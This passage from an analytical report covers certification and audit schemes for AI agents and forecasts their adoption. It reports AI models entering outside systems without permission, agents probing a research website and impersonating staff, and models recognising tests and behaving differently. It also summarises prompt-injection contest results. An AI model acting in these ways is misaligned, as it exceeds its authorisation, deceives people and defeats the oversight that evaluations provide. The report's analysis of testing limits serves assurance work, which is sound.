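ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation has to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, set objectives, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. A certification body checks that it does these things, returns each year, and reassesses it after three years. ISO/IEC 27001 works the same way for information security.

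The certificate is evidence that a company has a process for finding and handling problems with its AI. The standard does not set a maximum error rate. Suppose two certified vendors' agents each issue 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $60. One agent sends 1% of its refunds to the wrong person, or $6,000 a month, and the other sends 5%, or $30,000. The second vendor could have measured its error rate, recorded it as an acceptable risk and reviewed it every year without violating the standard.

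A retailer can learn more from the certificate by also asking for the scope document and the "statement of applicability". The scope might not include the refund agent. In the statement, the certified company lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out.

Certification bodies need accreditation too. Schellman, the first American one to get it, took about eight months, from February to September 2024, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. Officials from the American accreditation body watched Schellman audit two companies, Evisort and StackAware, and then examined Schellman's own procedures.

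At first the process required companies to make their algorithms transparent. Schellman objected that algorithms are trade secrets, and the accreditation body eventually agreed. The objection was reasonable, since few companies would have published their algorithms, but Schellman also had a commercial interest in a certificate that clients would buy. The change left open how an auditor should check for bias and invented facts without seeing how the system works. Letting auditors inspect algorithms in confidence might have been a better compromise.

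Schellman had signed 26 clients for the certificate by the time of the article. That figure counts one firm's contracts, not certificates, so it is a poor guide to the size of the market. Some large sellers were early to get certified, including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, which had both announced certificates by January 2025. Microsoft appears to ask for the certificate from some suppliers whose AI has sensitive uses, but that is far from buyers requiring it by default.

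ISO/IEC 42001 also predates the wide sale of agents. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, told Accounting Today that "none of these frameworks talk about agentic AI". A competent vendor would still list prompt injection as a risk, because the standard covers AI risks in general. But the standard does not require an outsider to test the agent by attacking it, as testers do for AIUC-1.

### Government testing and unfinished standards

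The US government has concentrated on models. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate their models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got around its protections.

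The tests concern national security, so they would be of limited use to the retailer even if it could read the results. Testing a model in a laboratory also leaves out the tools, instructions and permissions that the vendor adds to turn it into a refund agent.

A separate, voluntary federal framework for reviewing the most advanced models, known as frontier models, was still unpublished in September. It supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release the framework. While its criteria are secret, a buyer can't know what a favourable review means.

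NIST's work on agents is closer to what buyers need. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls, which FedRAMP already uses, to several kinds of AI system. Its plan included separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents working together. In early 2026 it asked for comments on agent security and began an initiative on agent standards. NIST writes controls but doesn't usually check companies against them, so someone else would have to turn them into an assessment, as FedRAMP did for cloud services.

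The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to specify how companies can meet its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline for producing these standards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest for most uses. ISO/IEC 42001 could not directly replace the missing standards, because it certifies an organisation and the Act regulates particular AI systems, so the standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

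The British government has paid more attention to the assessors. Its roadmap of September 2025 favoured starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, and leaving formal certification for later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the British AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap is now labelled as published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, so the current government may have other plans.

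### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord signed by Trump and six AI companies is two pages long and has four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

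The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
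| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the internal and external auditors and see that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor that observed the controls for six months after the standards took effect, as in a longer SOC 2 Type II report, could not finish before the end of July 2027. The companies also have no deadline for completing an audit, so one could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and starting the work much later.

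Companies face no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The companies still have reasons to comply. They made the promise in public, and OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company being sued would want to show a court that outsiders had checked its controls, but it might not want a very thorough check, because the findings could also help the plaintiffs.

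The accord could eventually help buyers of agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most agents use, all signed it, so the audits would examine companies that agent vendors can leave out of their SOC 2 reports. But the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board, so the vendor and the retailer may never see the findings.

### Who counts as an auditor

The accord does not define who may act as the "auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also leaves out what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both comply even if one let the firm that had designed its controls examine only a few of them, while the other gave an unconnected firm full access.

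Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) makes a similar case for rules. Its author, like Desai, works in the auditing business. The commentary discloses this interest and argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and is an authorised AIUC-1 auditor. Desai praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC without mentioning that authorisation in the same passage.

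The critics' interest has more bearing on their proposed solution than on whether the gap exists. Anyone can read two pages and see that they don't define an auditor. But requiring minimum qualifications and accreditation would favour firms that already have them, and might exclude a small research group that is very good at testing models. Desai partly acknowledges this problem. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls, but Desai thinks neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

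Commentators who don't sell audits have been less specific. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Even qualified auditors would lack agreed tests for AI systems, and they would face problems that don't arise when an accountant checks for two-factor login. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

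### What a law could add

On 2 June 2026, nearly four months before the accord, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan produced a discussion draft that gave the critics a more detailed answer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would create licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit the largest developers. The process would have five steps.

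1. **Licence.** An assessor gives the director of CAISI a plan of its methods and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. **Hiring.** A developer must hire a licensed assessor within a year of the law's enactment, and again every six months. The rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.
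3. **Access.** The developer opens its unredacted records, staff and systems to the assessor, who must report any important limits on that access.
4. **Report.** The assessor sends its findings to CAISI. A senior person signs a statement that the report is accurate and that the firm has no conflicts of interest.
5. **Follow-up.** The developer sends CAISI its own response within 30 days. If the assessor later decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report the change.

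The draft includes two of the reforms that seem to have worked on pollution auditors in Gujarat. CAISI could order another audit to reproduce an assessor's findings. It would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out not to be safe enough, which would give assessors a reason to be accurate.

The developer would still choose its own assessor, whereas in Gujarat the researchers assigned auditors at random. A lenient assessor could therefore win business until CAISI caught it.

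A developer that failed to hire an assessor would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A month's delay could cost a company just above the revenue threshold 6% of its annual revenue, but the same penalty would have little effect on far larger developers.

The bill would not help the retailer much because its audits concern catastrophic risks. It defines these as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks. The refund agent would have to make five million wrong payments of $200 each to reach the financial threshold. The audit reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

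CAISI would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The first audit would be due after a year and the rest every six months, so each developer could be audited about five times before CAISI expired.

U.S. Senators Young and Cantwell introduced another bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, on 26 February. It would address the shortage of reliable tests by establishing standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI.

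Both bills faced obstacles by the autumn. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was deadlocked over AI and that Trump opposed federal legislation. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### The five milestones

Of the schemes here, ISO/IEC 42001 and the White House accord have the clearest dates. The accord's published text is much less detailed than a standard, so the accord has only partly met its second milestone.

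| Milestone | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before 2023; no exact date | 2026, after AI models broke into outside systems |
| First published version | December 2023 | 29 September 2026, without detailed criteria |
| First independent assessment | By September 2024, when Schellman had audited two companies for its accreditation | Not yet; companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors |
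| Default demand by large buyers | Not yet, though Microsoft appears to ask some suppliers for it | Not yet; the pressure comes from the White House, not from buyers |
| First publicised failure | None known | Not applicable until a company passes an audit |

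## What the cases share and what they predict for AI agents

Large buyers do not yet routinely ask for any agent certificate. The five older schemes have had about 15 to 22 years to reach that point, and their dates give a rough idea of how long AIUC-1 and its rivals might take.

### Six schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who drove it | Trigger | First published version | First independent assessment | Default demand | First publicised failure |
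|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Large banks, under pressure from supervisors | 2004–2005 | February 2006 | 2005, in the pilot | From 2006 at the founding banks; no date for the wider market | Not applicable |
| PCI DSS | Card networks | 1999–2000 | 15 December 2004 | By March 2006 | September 2007 | By January 2009 |
| SOC 2 | The accountants' professional body | 2000s, with open criticism by 2010 | 2011 | Probably 2011 | About 2020 | By March 2026 |
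| CAIQ and STAR | A non-profit coalition | 2009–2010 | 12 October 2010 | 2013 or 2014 | 2011 at eBay; no date for the wider market | No reliable date |
| FedRAMP | The White House budget office | 2009–2010 | 6 January 2012 | 2012 | June 2014 | By March 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | A start-up that sells certification and insurance | By mid-2025 | July 2025 | By spring 2026 | Not yet | None known |

The two March 2026 dates are the latest possible ones. LiteLLM, which held a SOC 2 report, was breached that month, but other companies with SOC 2 reports had probably been breached years earlier. The FedRAMP entry is a news report about a doubtful approval, and an actual breach may have come before it.

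### How long each step took

Many of these dates are vague, so the gaps below, in years, rely on some conventions. A date given only as a year counts as 1 July, and a two-year range counts as the 1 January between the two years. SOC 2's trigger is dated to 2010, when Gartner criticised the misuse of SAS 70.

| Scheme | Trigger to publication | Publication to independent assessment | Publication to default demand | Publication to failure |
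|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Jan 2005 to Feb 2006 = 1.1 | Feb 2006 back to July 2005 = −0.6 | No date | Not applicable |
| PCI DSS | Jan 2000 to Dec 2004 = 5.0 | Dec 2004 to Mar 2006 = 1.2 at most | Dec 2004 to Sept 2007 = 2.8 | Dec 2004 to Jan 2009 = 4.1 |
| SOC 2 | July 2010 to July 2011 = 1.0 | July 2011 to July 2011 = 0 | July 2011 to July 2020 = 9.0 | July 2011 to Mar 2026 = 14.7 at most |
| CAIQ and STAR | Jan 2010 to Oct 2010 = 0.8 | Oct 2010 to Jan 2014 = 3.2 | No date | No date |
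| FedRAMP | Jan 2010 to Jan 2012 = 2.0 | Jan 2012 to July 2012 = 0.5 | Jan 2012 to June 2014 = 2.4 | Jan 2012 to Mar 2026 = 14.2 at most |
| **Median** | **1.1** | **0.5** | **2.8** | **Too few dates** |
| **Range** | **0.8 to 5.0** | **−0.6 to 3.2** | **2.4 to 9.0** | **Too few dates** |

The median of 1.1 years from trigger to publication is sensitive to the date chosen for SOC 2's trigger. Vendors had misused SAS 70 reports for years before Gartner complained, and if the trigger came any earlier than mid-2009, the median rises to 2.0 years.

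The median of 2.8 years to default demand is more misleading because it leaves out the SIG and the CAIQ. Nobody knows when the wider market began to expect either of them, or whether it ever did. If both took longer than SOC 2, the five gaps would be 2.4, 2.8, 9.0 and two longer ones, with a median of 9.0 years.

The gaps were short for PCI DSS and FedRAMP, which were backed by a card network and a budget office respectively. At their pace, large buyers would expect AIUC-1 between December 2027 and May 2028, or in mid-2034 at SOC 2's pace.

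### AIUC-1 after 15 months

Goldman (2025) reported AIUC's launch on 23 July 2025, and Bramwell reported its joint offering with the AICPA on 19 October 2026, almost 15 months later. Schellman became the first authorised auditor about six months after the launch (Schellman, 2026), and the Cloud Security Alliance opened its registry to AIUC-1 certificates after eleven months. The first reported certificate came about 0.6 years after the standard was published, close to the median for the older schemes.

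The start-up behind AIUC-1 won over the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, in fifteen months, which is at the fast end of a normal range. The nearest older equivalent, the Cloud Security Alliance's endorsement of SOC 2 in February 2013, came 14 to 25 months after the AICPA introduced SOC 2, depending on when in 2011 the count starts. The joint offering is still a pilot, according to the Journal of Accountancy, with a full launch expected in early 2027, 18 to 20 months after AIUC-1 appeared.

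SOC 2 then took about seven years to become a condition of sale. An endorsement makes a scheme easier to sell, but the AICPA can't make a retailer demand AIUC-1, just as the Cloud Security Alliance couldn't make one demand SOC 2.

### Which patterns hold

Nearly every older scheme reused existing material. FedRAMP took its controls from NIST's catalogue, PCI DSS combined the card brands' rules, and SOC 2 reused the criteria from WebTrust and SysTrust. The banks used a format that accountants already had for on-site checks. The CAIQ fits this pattern least well, because the Cloud Security Alliance based its questions on its own catalogue of controls, which was only six months old. The Alliance later built the registry's Level 2 on an existing standard, ISO/IEC 27001.

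AIUC-1 also borrows from existing audits and standards. Accounting firms audit its controls, and Sensiba says companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start because many of the controls overlap. The quarterly test attacks on the agent are the main part that SOC 2 auditors have not done before.

Only the CAIQ clearly began with vendors assessing themselves and added outside checks later. The banks did the reverse, testing vendors on site in 2005 and then making a questionnaire out of the leftover questions. SOC 2 and FedRAMP used outside assessors from the beginning, and the order for PCI DSS is unclear from the available dates. It was therefore not unusual for AIUC-1 to start with outside auditors.

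Buyers have usually been slow to consolidate. The two bank utilities, KY3P and TruSight, stayed separate until January 2023, more than seven years after KY3P's launch, and the FDIC was still drafting a plan for reusable assessments in 2026. The five card brands behind PCI DSS moved faster, putting one council in charge of the standard within 21 months of its first version, probably because they were few and each could keep its own penalties.

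Enforcement has mostly depended on whoever controls access to the market. Visa could fine a merchant's bank, so merchants complied with PCI DSS. FedRAMP fits this pattern less well, because 15 of 24 agencies used unapproved services even though the budget office had the authority to stop them. SOC 2 is the exception, because cloud vendors without a report began to lose contracts even though nobody could shut them out of the whole market. Its adoption took about three times as long as that of PCI DSS.

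### Correcting for schemes that faded

Five cases are too few to support precise predictions, and they influenced one another. The Cloud Security Alliance endorsed SOC 2 and accepts it as a route into its own registry, for instance. All five schemes also survived, which makes success look more common than it is. Four others did less well:

| Scheme | Started | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WebTrust for online commerce, and SysTrust | 1997 and 1999 | The AICPA merged them in 2003, and their criteria survived in SOC 2 |
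| Vendor Security Alliance questionnaire | 2016 | Thousands of companies downloaded it, but its later use is unclear |
| TruSight | 2017 | The owner of its rival, KY3P, bought it in 2023 |
| EUCS | 2019 | It was still a draft in January 2026 |

Of the nine schemes, only PCI DSS and FedRAMP are known to have become default requirements within four years. The EU's cloud scheme, EUCS, had government backing but never got past a draft. The other six had no single body that could exclude a vendor from the market.

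AIUC-1 has no such body behind it either. Zero successes in six doesn't mean the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which gives one in eight, or 12.5%. The true rate may be lower, because the four added schemes are only those that left enough of a record to find.

AI also changes faster than cloud software did, which could make the dates earlier or later. Buyers may want evidence sooner because agents can do more damage. But AIUC plans to revise its standard every quarter, or about 11 times in 2.8 years, and some buyers may wait until it changes less often. Accountants' rule-making doesn't seem to have sped up much. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that the AICPA issued draft changes to its attestation standards in February 2026 and had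 no final standard six months later.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The probabilities are this report's own estimates. The historical rates inform them, but judgement supplies the rest.

| Forecast | Deadline | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AICPA and AIUC's joint offering leaves its pilot phase | 30 June 2027 | 80% | Either partner announces the full launch |
| The AICPA issues final SOC 2 criteria that address AI | 31 December 2027 | 90% | The final text names AI in at least one criterion or point of focus |
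| Those criteria include a full criterion specific to AI | 31 December 2027 | 10% | The final text names AI in a criterion itself |
| At least 100 organisations hold AIUC-1 certificates | 31 December 2028 | 55% | A public registry, or a count of announcements if there is none |
| At least 1,000 organisations hold them | 31 December 2030 | 15% | The same count |
| One large buyer requires an agent certificate from its vendors | 31 December 2028 | 60% | A Fortune 500 company publishes the requirement |
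| Large buyers require one by default | 31 December 2030 | 25% | Twenty Fortune 500 companies publish the requirement, or most respondents in a survey of at least 100 large companies report having one |
| A US federal law makes developers of frontier models hire independent assessors | 31 December 2028 | 15% | Enactment |
| A national government or the EU requires outside tests of AI agents | 31 December 2030 | 30% | A binding law or purchasing rule names agents and requires someone other than the vendor to test them |
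| AIUC-1 merges into another scheme | 31 December 2030 | 40% | Another standards body or rival buys AIUC-1 or adopts its requirements as its own |
| Most large buyers stop sending their own AI questions to certified vendors | 31 December 2030 | 10% | A survey of at least 100 large buyers; without one, the forecast is void |
| A certified agent has a publicised failure | 31 December 2028 | 65% | A news report, court filing or vendor's notice describes harm to an outsider from an agent with a current certificate |

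For the two forecasts about demand, a requirement counts even if it covers only agents that can spend money or change records. A certificate for a standard that competes with AIUC-1 also counts if an outsider tested the agent itself.

### SOC 2 and the joint offering

The AICPA has plenty of time to finish the new SOC 2 criteria, because comments on the draft close on 15 January 2027, eleven and a half months before the criteria would take effect. Umesh reports that the AICPA already calls them the 2027 criteria. Accounting firms have little reason to oppose the AI points of focus, because a vendor probably won't have to meet every one. A full criterion on AI would be harder to adopt, since it could apply even to vendors that don't use AI.

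The joint offering's deadline allows for a delay of about three months. FedRAMP 20x opened nearly three months later than planned in 2026, and a pilot can easily turn up problems that take that long to fix.

### How many certificates

Public sources name at least eight certificate holders, and not all of them sell the certified agent. For example, KPMG's agent interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise, according to CFO Dive.

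The Cloud Security Alliance's registry grew roughly 76% a year, from about 12 providers in August 2012 to 500 cloud offerings in March 2019. At that rate, the number of AIUC-1 holders would grow from eight to about 25 by the end of 2028 and 77 by the end of 2030. To reach 100 by the end of 2028, it would have to multiply by about 3.5 each year.

That is much faster, but several things favour AIUC-1. Eight is a minimum, at least six firms can already audit vendors, and the AICPA gives those firms a new product to sell to their SOC 2 clients. Still, reaching 1,000 would take two more years of the same growth, and early growth is usually the easiest because the first customers are the most eager to advertise a certificate.

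### Demand from buyers and governments

A single large buyer could act quickly, as eBay did within months of the Cloud Security Alliance announcing its registry. AIUC also has many potential buyers to persuade among the security chiefs in its advisory group. But the forecast counts only published supplier terms, and many companies keep theirs private.

Default demand depends heavily on whether a card network, a large marketplace or a government purchaser takes up agent certificates. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one does so by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that default demand then follows by 2030. If none does, the chance is 12.5%, the figure from the historical record. The overall chance is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.125, or about 27%, which the table rounds down to 25%.

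Even keen buyers may not want certificates for every agent. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG, told CFO Dive that some agents don't need independent certification, and that testing should depend on an agent's authority, access and potential impact. A retailer following that advice would ask for a certificate for its refund agent but perhaps not for one that summarises support tickets.

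A federal law on frontier developers looks unlikely before 2029. In autumn 2026, Congress was deadlocked over AI, and the White House had settled on a voluntary accord with developers. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans, but having many proposals doesn't mean that one will become law.

A purchasing rule would be easier. The White House created FedRAMP with a memorandum and made it compulsory for agencies two and a half years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends using government purchasing to require audits, particularly in fields such as health and defence. (Two of its many authors work for AIUC.) The proposal covers companies that develop the most advanced models, so a government would have to extend it to agents. The EU's slow progress on cloud certification is the main reason to keep the estimate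 at 30%.

### Consolidation and the first failure

AIUC-1 already has competitors for the same budgets. PwC (2025) launched an AI assurance service seven weeks before AIUC launched, and Deloitte and EY have been developing services too, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*. A merger wouldn't necessarily mean AIUC-1 had failed. WebTrust's seal for online shops faded, but accountants still use criteria descended from it in SOC 2 examinations.

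The estimated chance that buyers will drop their own questions is only 10% because banks, universities and cloud customers all kept asking extra questions after they had a common form.

The chance of a publicised failure depends on how many certificates there are and how often certified agents fail in public. A simple estimate uses two growth rates and two failure rates. It counts certificates in certificate-years, where one certificate-year is one certificate held for one year. If the number of holders multiplies by 3.5 each year, there will be about 82 certificate-years in total across 2027 and 2028. At the registry's slower growth rate, there will be about 30.

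| Yearly chance of a publicised failure per holder | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 56% |
| 4% | 71% | 96% |

The four results average 62%. The forecast table uses 65% because there may be more holders than the eight publicly known. The failure rates are guesses, and the calculation treats failures as independent, which they won't be if several agents use the same faulty model.

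### What others expect

Most published forecasts are too vague to check. According to Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, said that many firms were still exploring AI assurance but "tomorrow, they'll be delivering it". This prediction has partly come true, since accounting firms already audit AIUC-1 applicants, but it doesn't include how many clients will buy AI assurance.

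Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in Britain, was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that firms were "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance of an AI model, according to Scottish Financial News. Part of the concern was that an audit firm could be liable if a product it had assured failed. His view is compatible with 100 certificates by 2028, because an AIUC-1 certificate records the results of a set of tests and doesn't guarantee that the agent will always behave.

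*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* predicts that the certificate's standing will settle over several audit cycles, as auditors compete and buyers get better at judging the reports. The audits are annual, so several cycles starting in 2026 would end around 2030. That is consistent with this report's low probability that buyers will demand certification by default before then.

Some in the insurance trade already sell AI cover, while others doubt that customers want it yet. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell has announced a policy for smaller American businesses that use agents. If such insurers began asking for certificates, they could create demand for them among companies too small to dictate terms to a vendor. But Snape's *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (2026) reports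 that the head of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty expects a hard conversation with clients about potential losses and budgets.

If buyers of certificates also wait for losses, a publicised failure will come before default demand. The order was the reverse for PCI DSS, where Visa's deadline passed 16 months before Heartland announced its breach. The estimates here are consistent with failure coming first, with a 65% chance of a publicised failure by the end of 2028 and only a 25% chance of default demand by the end of 2030.

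## Where assurance of AI agents may fail

A certified agent could fail in public even if its vendor was honest and its auditor was careful. Cloud security questionnaires and certifications mostly check things that stay the same from day to day, such as whether a company requires two-factor login, but an agent can handle one refund request correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong.

American bank supervisors have long told banks how to check their statistical models, but they left AI agents out when they revised the guidance in 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the supervisors considered agents too "novel and rapidly evolving" to include.

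### Rare failures

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 2,000 requests and it handles all of them correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails each request independently with probability *p*, it passes all 2,000 with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2,000</sup>. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.15% and lower when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.15%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound.

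| Independent tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 3,300 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The known AIUC-1 certificates are in the middle of this range, with more than 900 tests for KPMG's agent and reportedly more than 2,000 scenarios for UiPath's.

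Tests are often not independent, which raises the bound. A tester might write 100 situations and reword each one 20 times. If the agent gets either all versions of a situation right or all of them wrong, the 2,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3%.

The best reply is that many failures cost little. A retailer that pays 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $60, would lose about $900 a month at a failure rate of 0.15%, and might well accept that loss. Records of real use can also lower the upper bound on the failure rate, to 0.001% after 300,000 refunds without an error. But someone has to check those refunds, because customers who get too much money seldom complain.

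The reply is much weaker for an agent that can delete a customer database. A failure rate of one in a million could matter for such an agent, and ruling out a higher rate would take three million tests without a failure.

### Attackers choose their inputs

None of these bounds covers attackers, who search for the requests that an agent gets wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

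An attack success rate of 0.5% offers little protection against a patient attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 500 times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The contestants' successes grew roughly in line with their attempts, so they weren't running out of ideas. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. A retailer that read only the agent's summaries could therefore miss a successful attack.

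The contest made attacks easier than they usually are because contestants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models are still vulnerable. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports success rates from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models in a November 2026 contest, which had 5.7 million attempts and also covered other kinds of attack. The tasks and attacks differ too much to compare rates between tests, but no model in any of them withstood every attack.

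Gray Swan, the company behind both contests, keeps repeating them with new attacks, which helps because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. The company's prompt injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model from the developer Reflection. A buyer still needs to see a model's scores, because a developer's sponsorship of a contest doesn't show that its model resists attacks. Reflection was co-sponsoring a Gray Swan contest, yet attacks on Beam succeeded 72.9% of the time in PromptArmor's tests.

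Vendors can also put safeguards around the model. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a design for groups of agents that stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another, agents using it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with individual safeguards. The 0% attack success rate isn't conclusive, because attackers who adapt have beaten earlier defences with the same reported rate.

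A cap in the payment system limits the damage even if an attack succeeds. If the cap is 50 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, a completely hijacked agent can pay out at most $10,000 an hour.

### Changes after the certificate

A certificate describes the agent the assessor tested, but the customer may be running a different one. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied let users choose among models from several providers, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools. An agent that offers five models and ten optional tools has 5 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or 5,120, possible configurations. A tester with 2,000 tests couldn't try them all.

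The choice of model makes a large difference to how often attacks succeed. In PromptArmor's results, the attack success rate was 91.4% for Grok 4.5 but 33.3% for Grok 4.7, so a vendor that upgraded would probably have a safer agent. An upgrade can also raise the rate, which was 31.4% for Kimi K3 and 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". It recommends that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if one stops being true. The refund agent's certificate could list the model version, the tools and the refund limit as assumptions. If the retailer raised the limit, the certificate would lapse for that retailer until someone tested the new limit.

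Retesting an agent after a change works well when the vendor knows about the change. The vendor could rerun its automated tests the same day, whereas AIUC-1's next quarterly retest might be weeks away. Retesting helps less when a model's developer changes something without announcing it, because the vendor would first have to notice the difference in the agent's behaviour.

### Tests that a model recognises

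Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects an evaluation, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested, and the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which adding or removing statements of this awareness had at most small effects on the answers of several open-weight models. Neither result settles the question, because a model may recognise a test without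 mentioning it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The earlier calculation could be wrong even if an agent recognises only some of the tests. Suppose an agent fails 1% of real requests, recognises nine tests in ten, and never fails a test it recognises. Only 200 of the 2,000 tests would then be informative, and the agent would have a 13% chance of passing them all. If it recognised none of the tests, its chance of passing all 2,000 would be about two in a billion.

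The most practical solution is to make tests look like ordinary work. With the retailer's permission, a tester could open customer accounts and file refund requests among the real ones, as mystery shoppers do in stores. This works better for testing how an agent handles refunds than how it handles disasters, which would be too risky to stage on a live system.

Testing agents on live systems can also harm bystanders. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events that October in which agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data.

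Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try adjusting its internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which researchers did this. A vendor that rents its model from another company usually can't.

### Agents that work together

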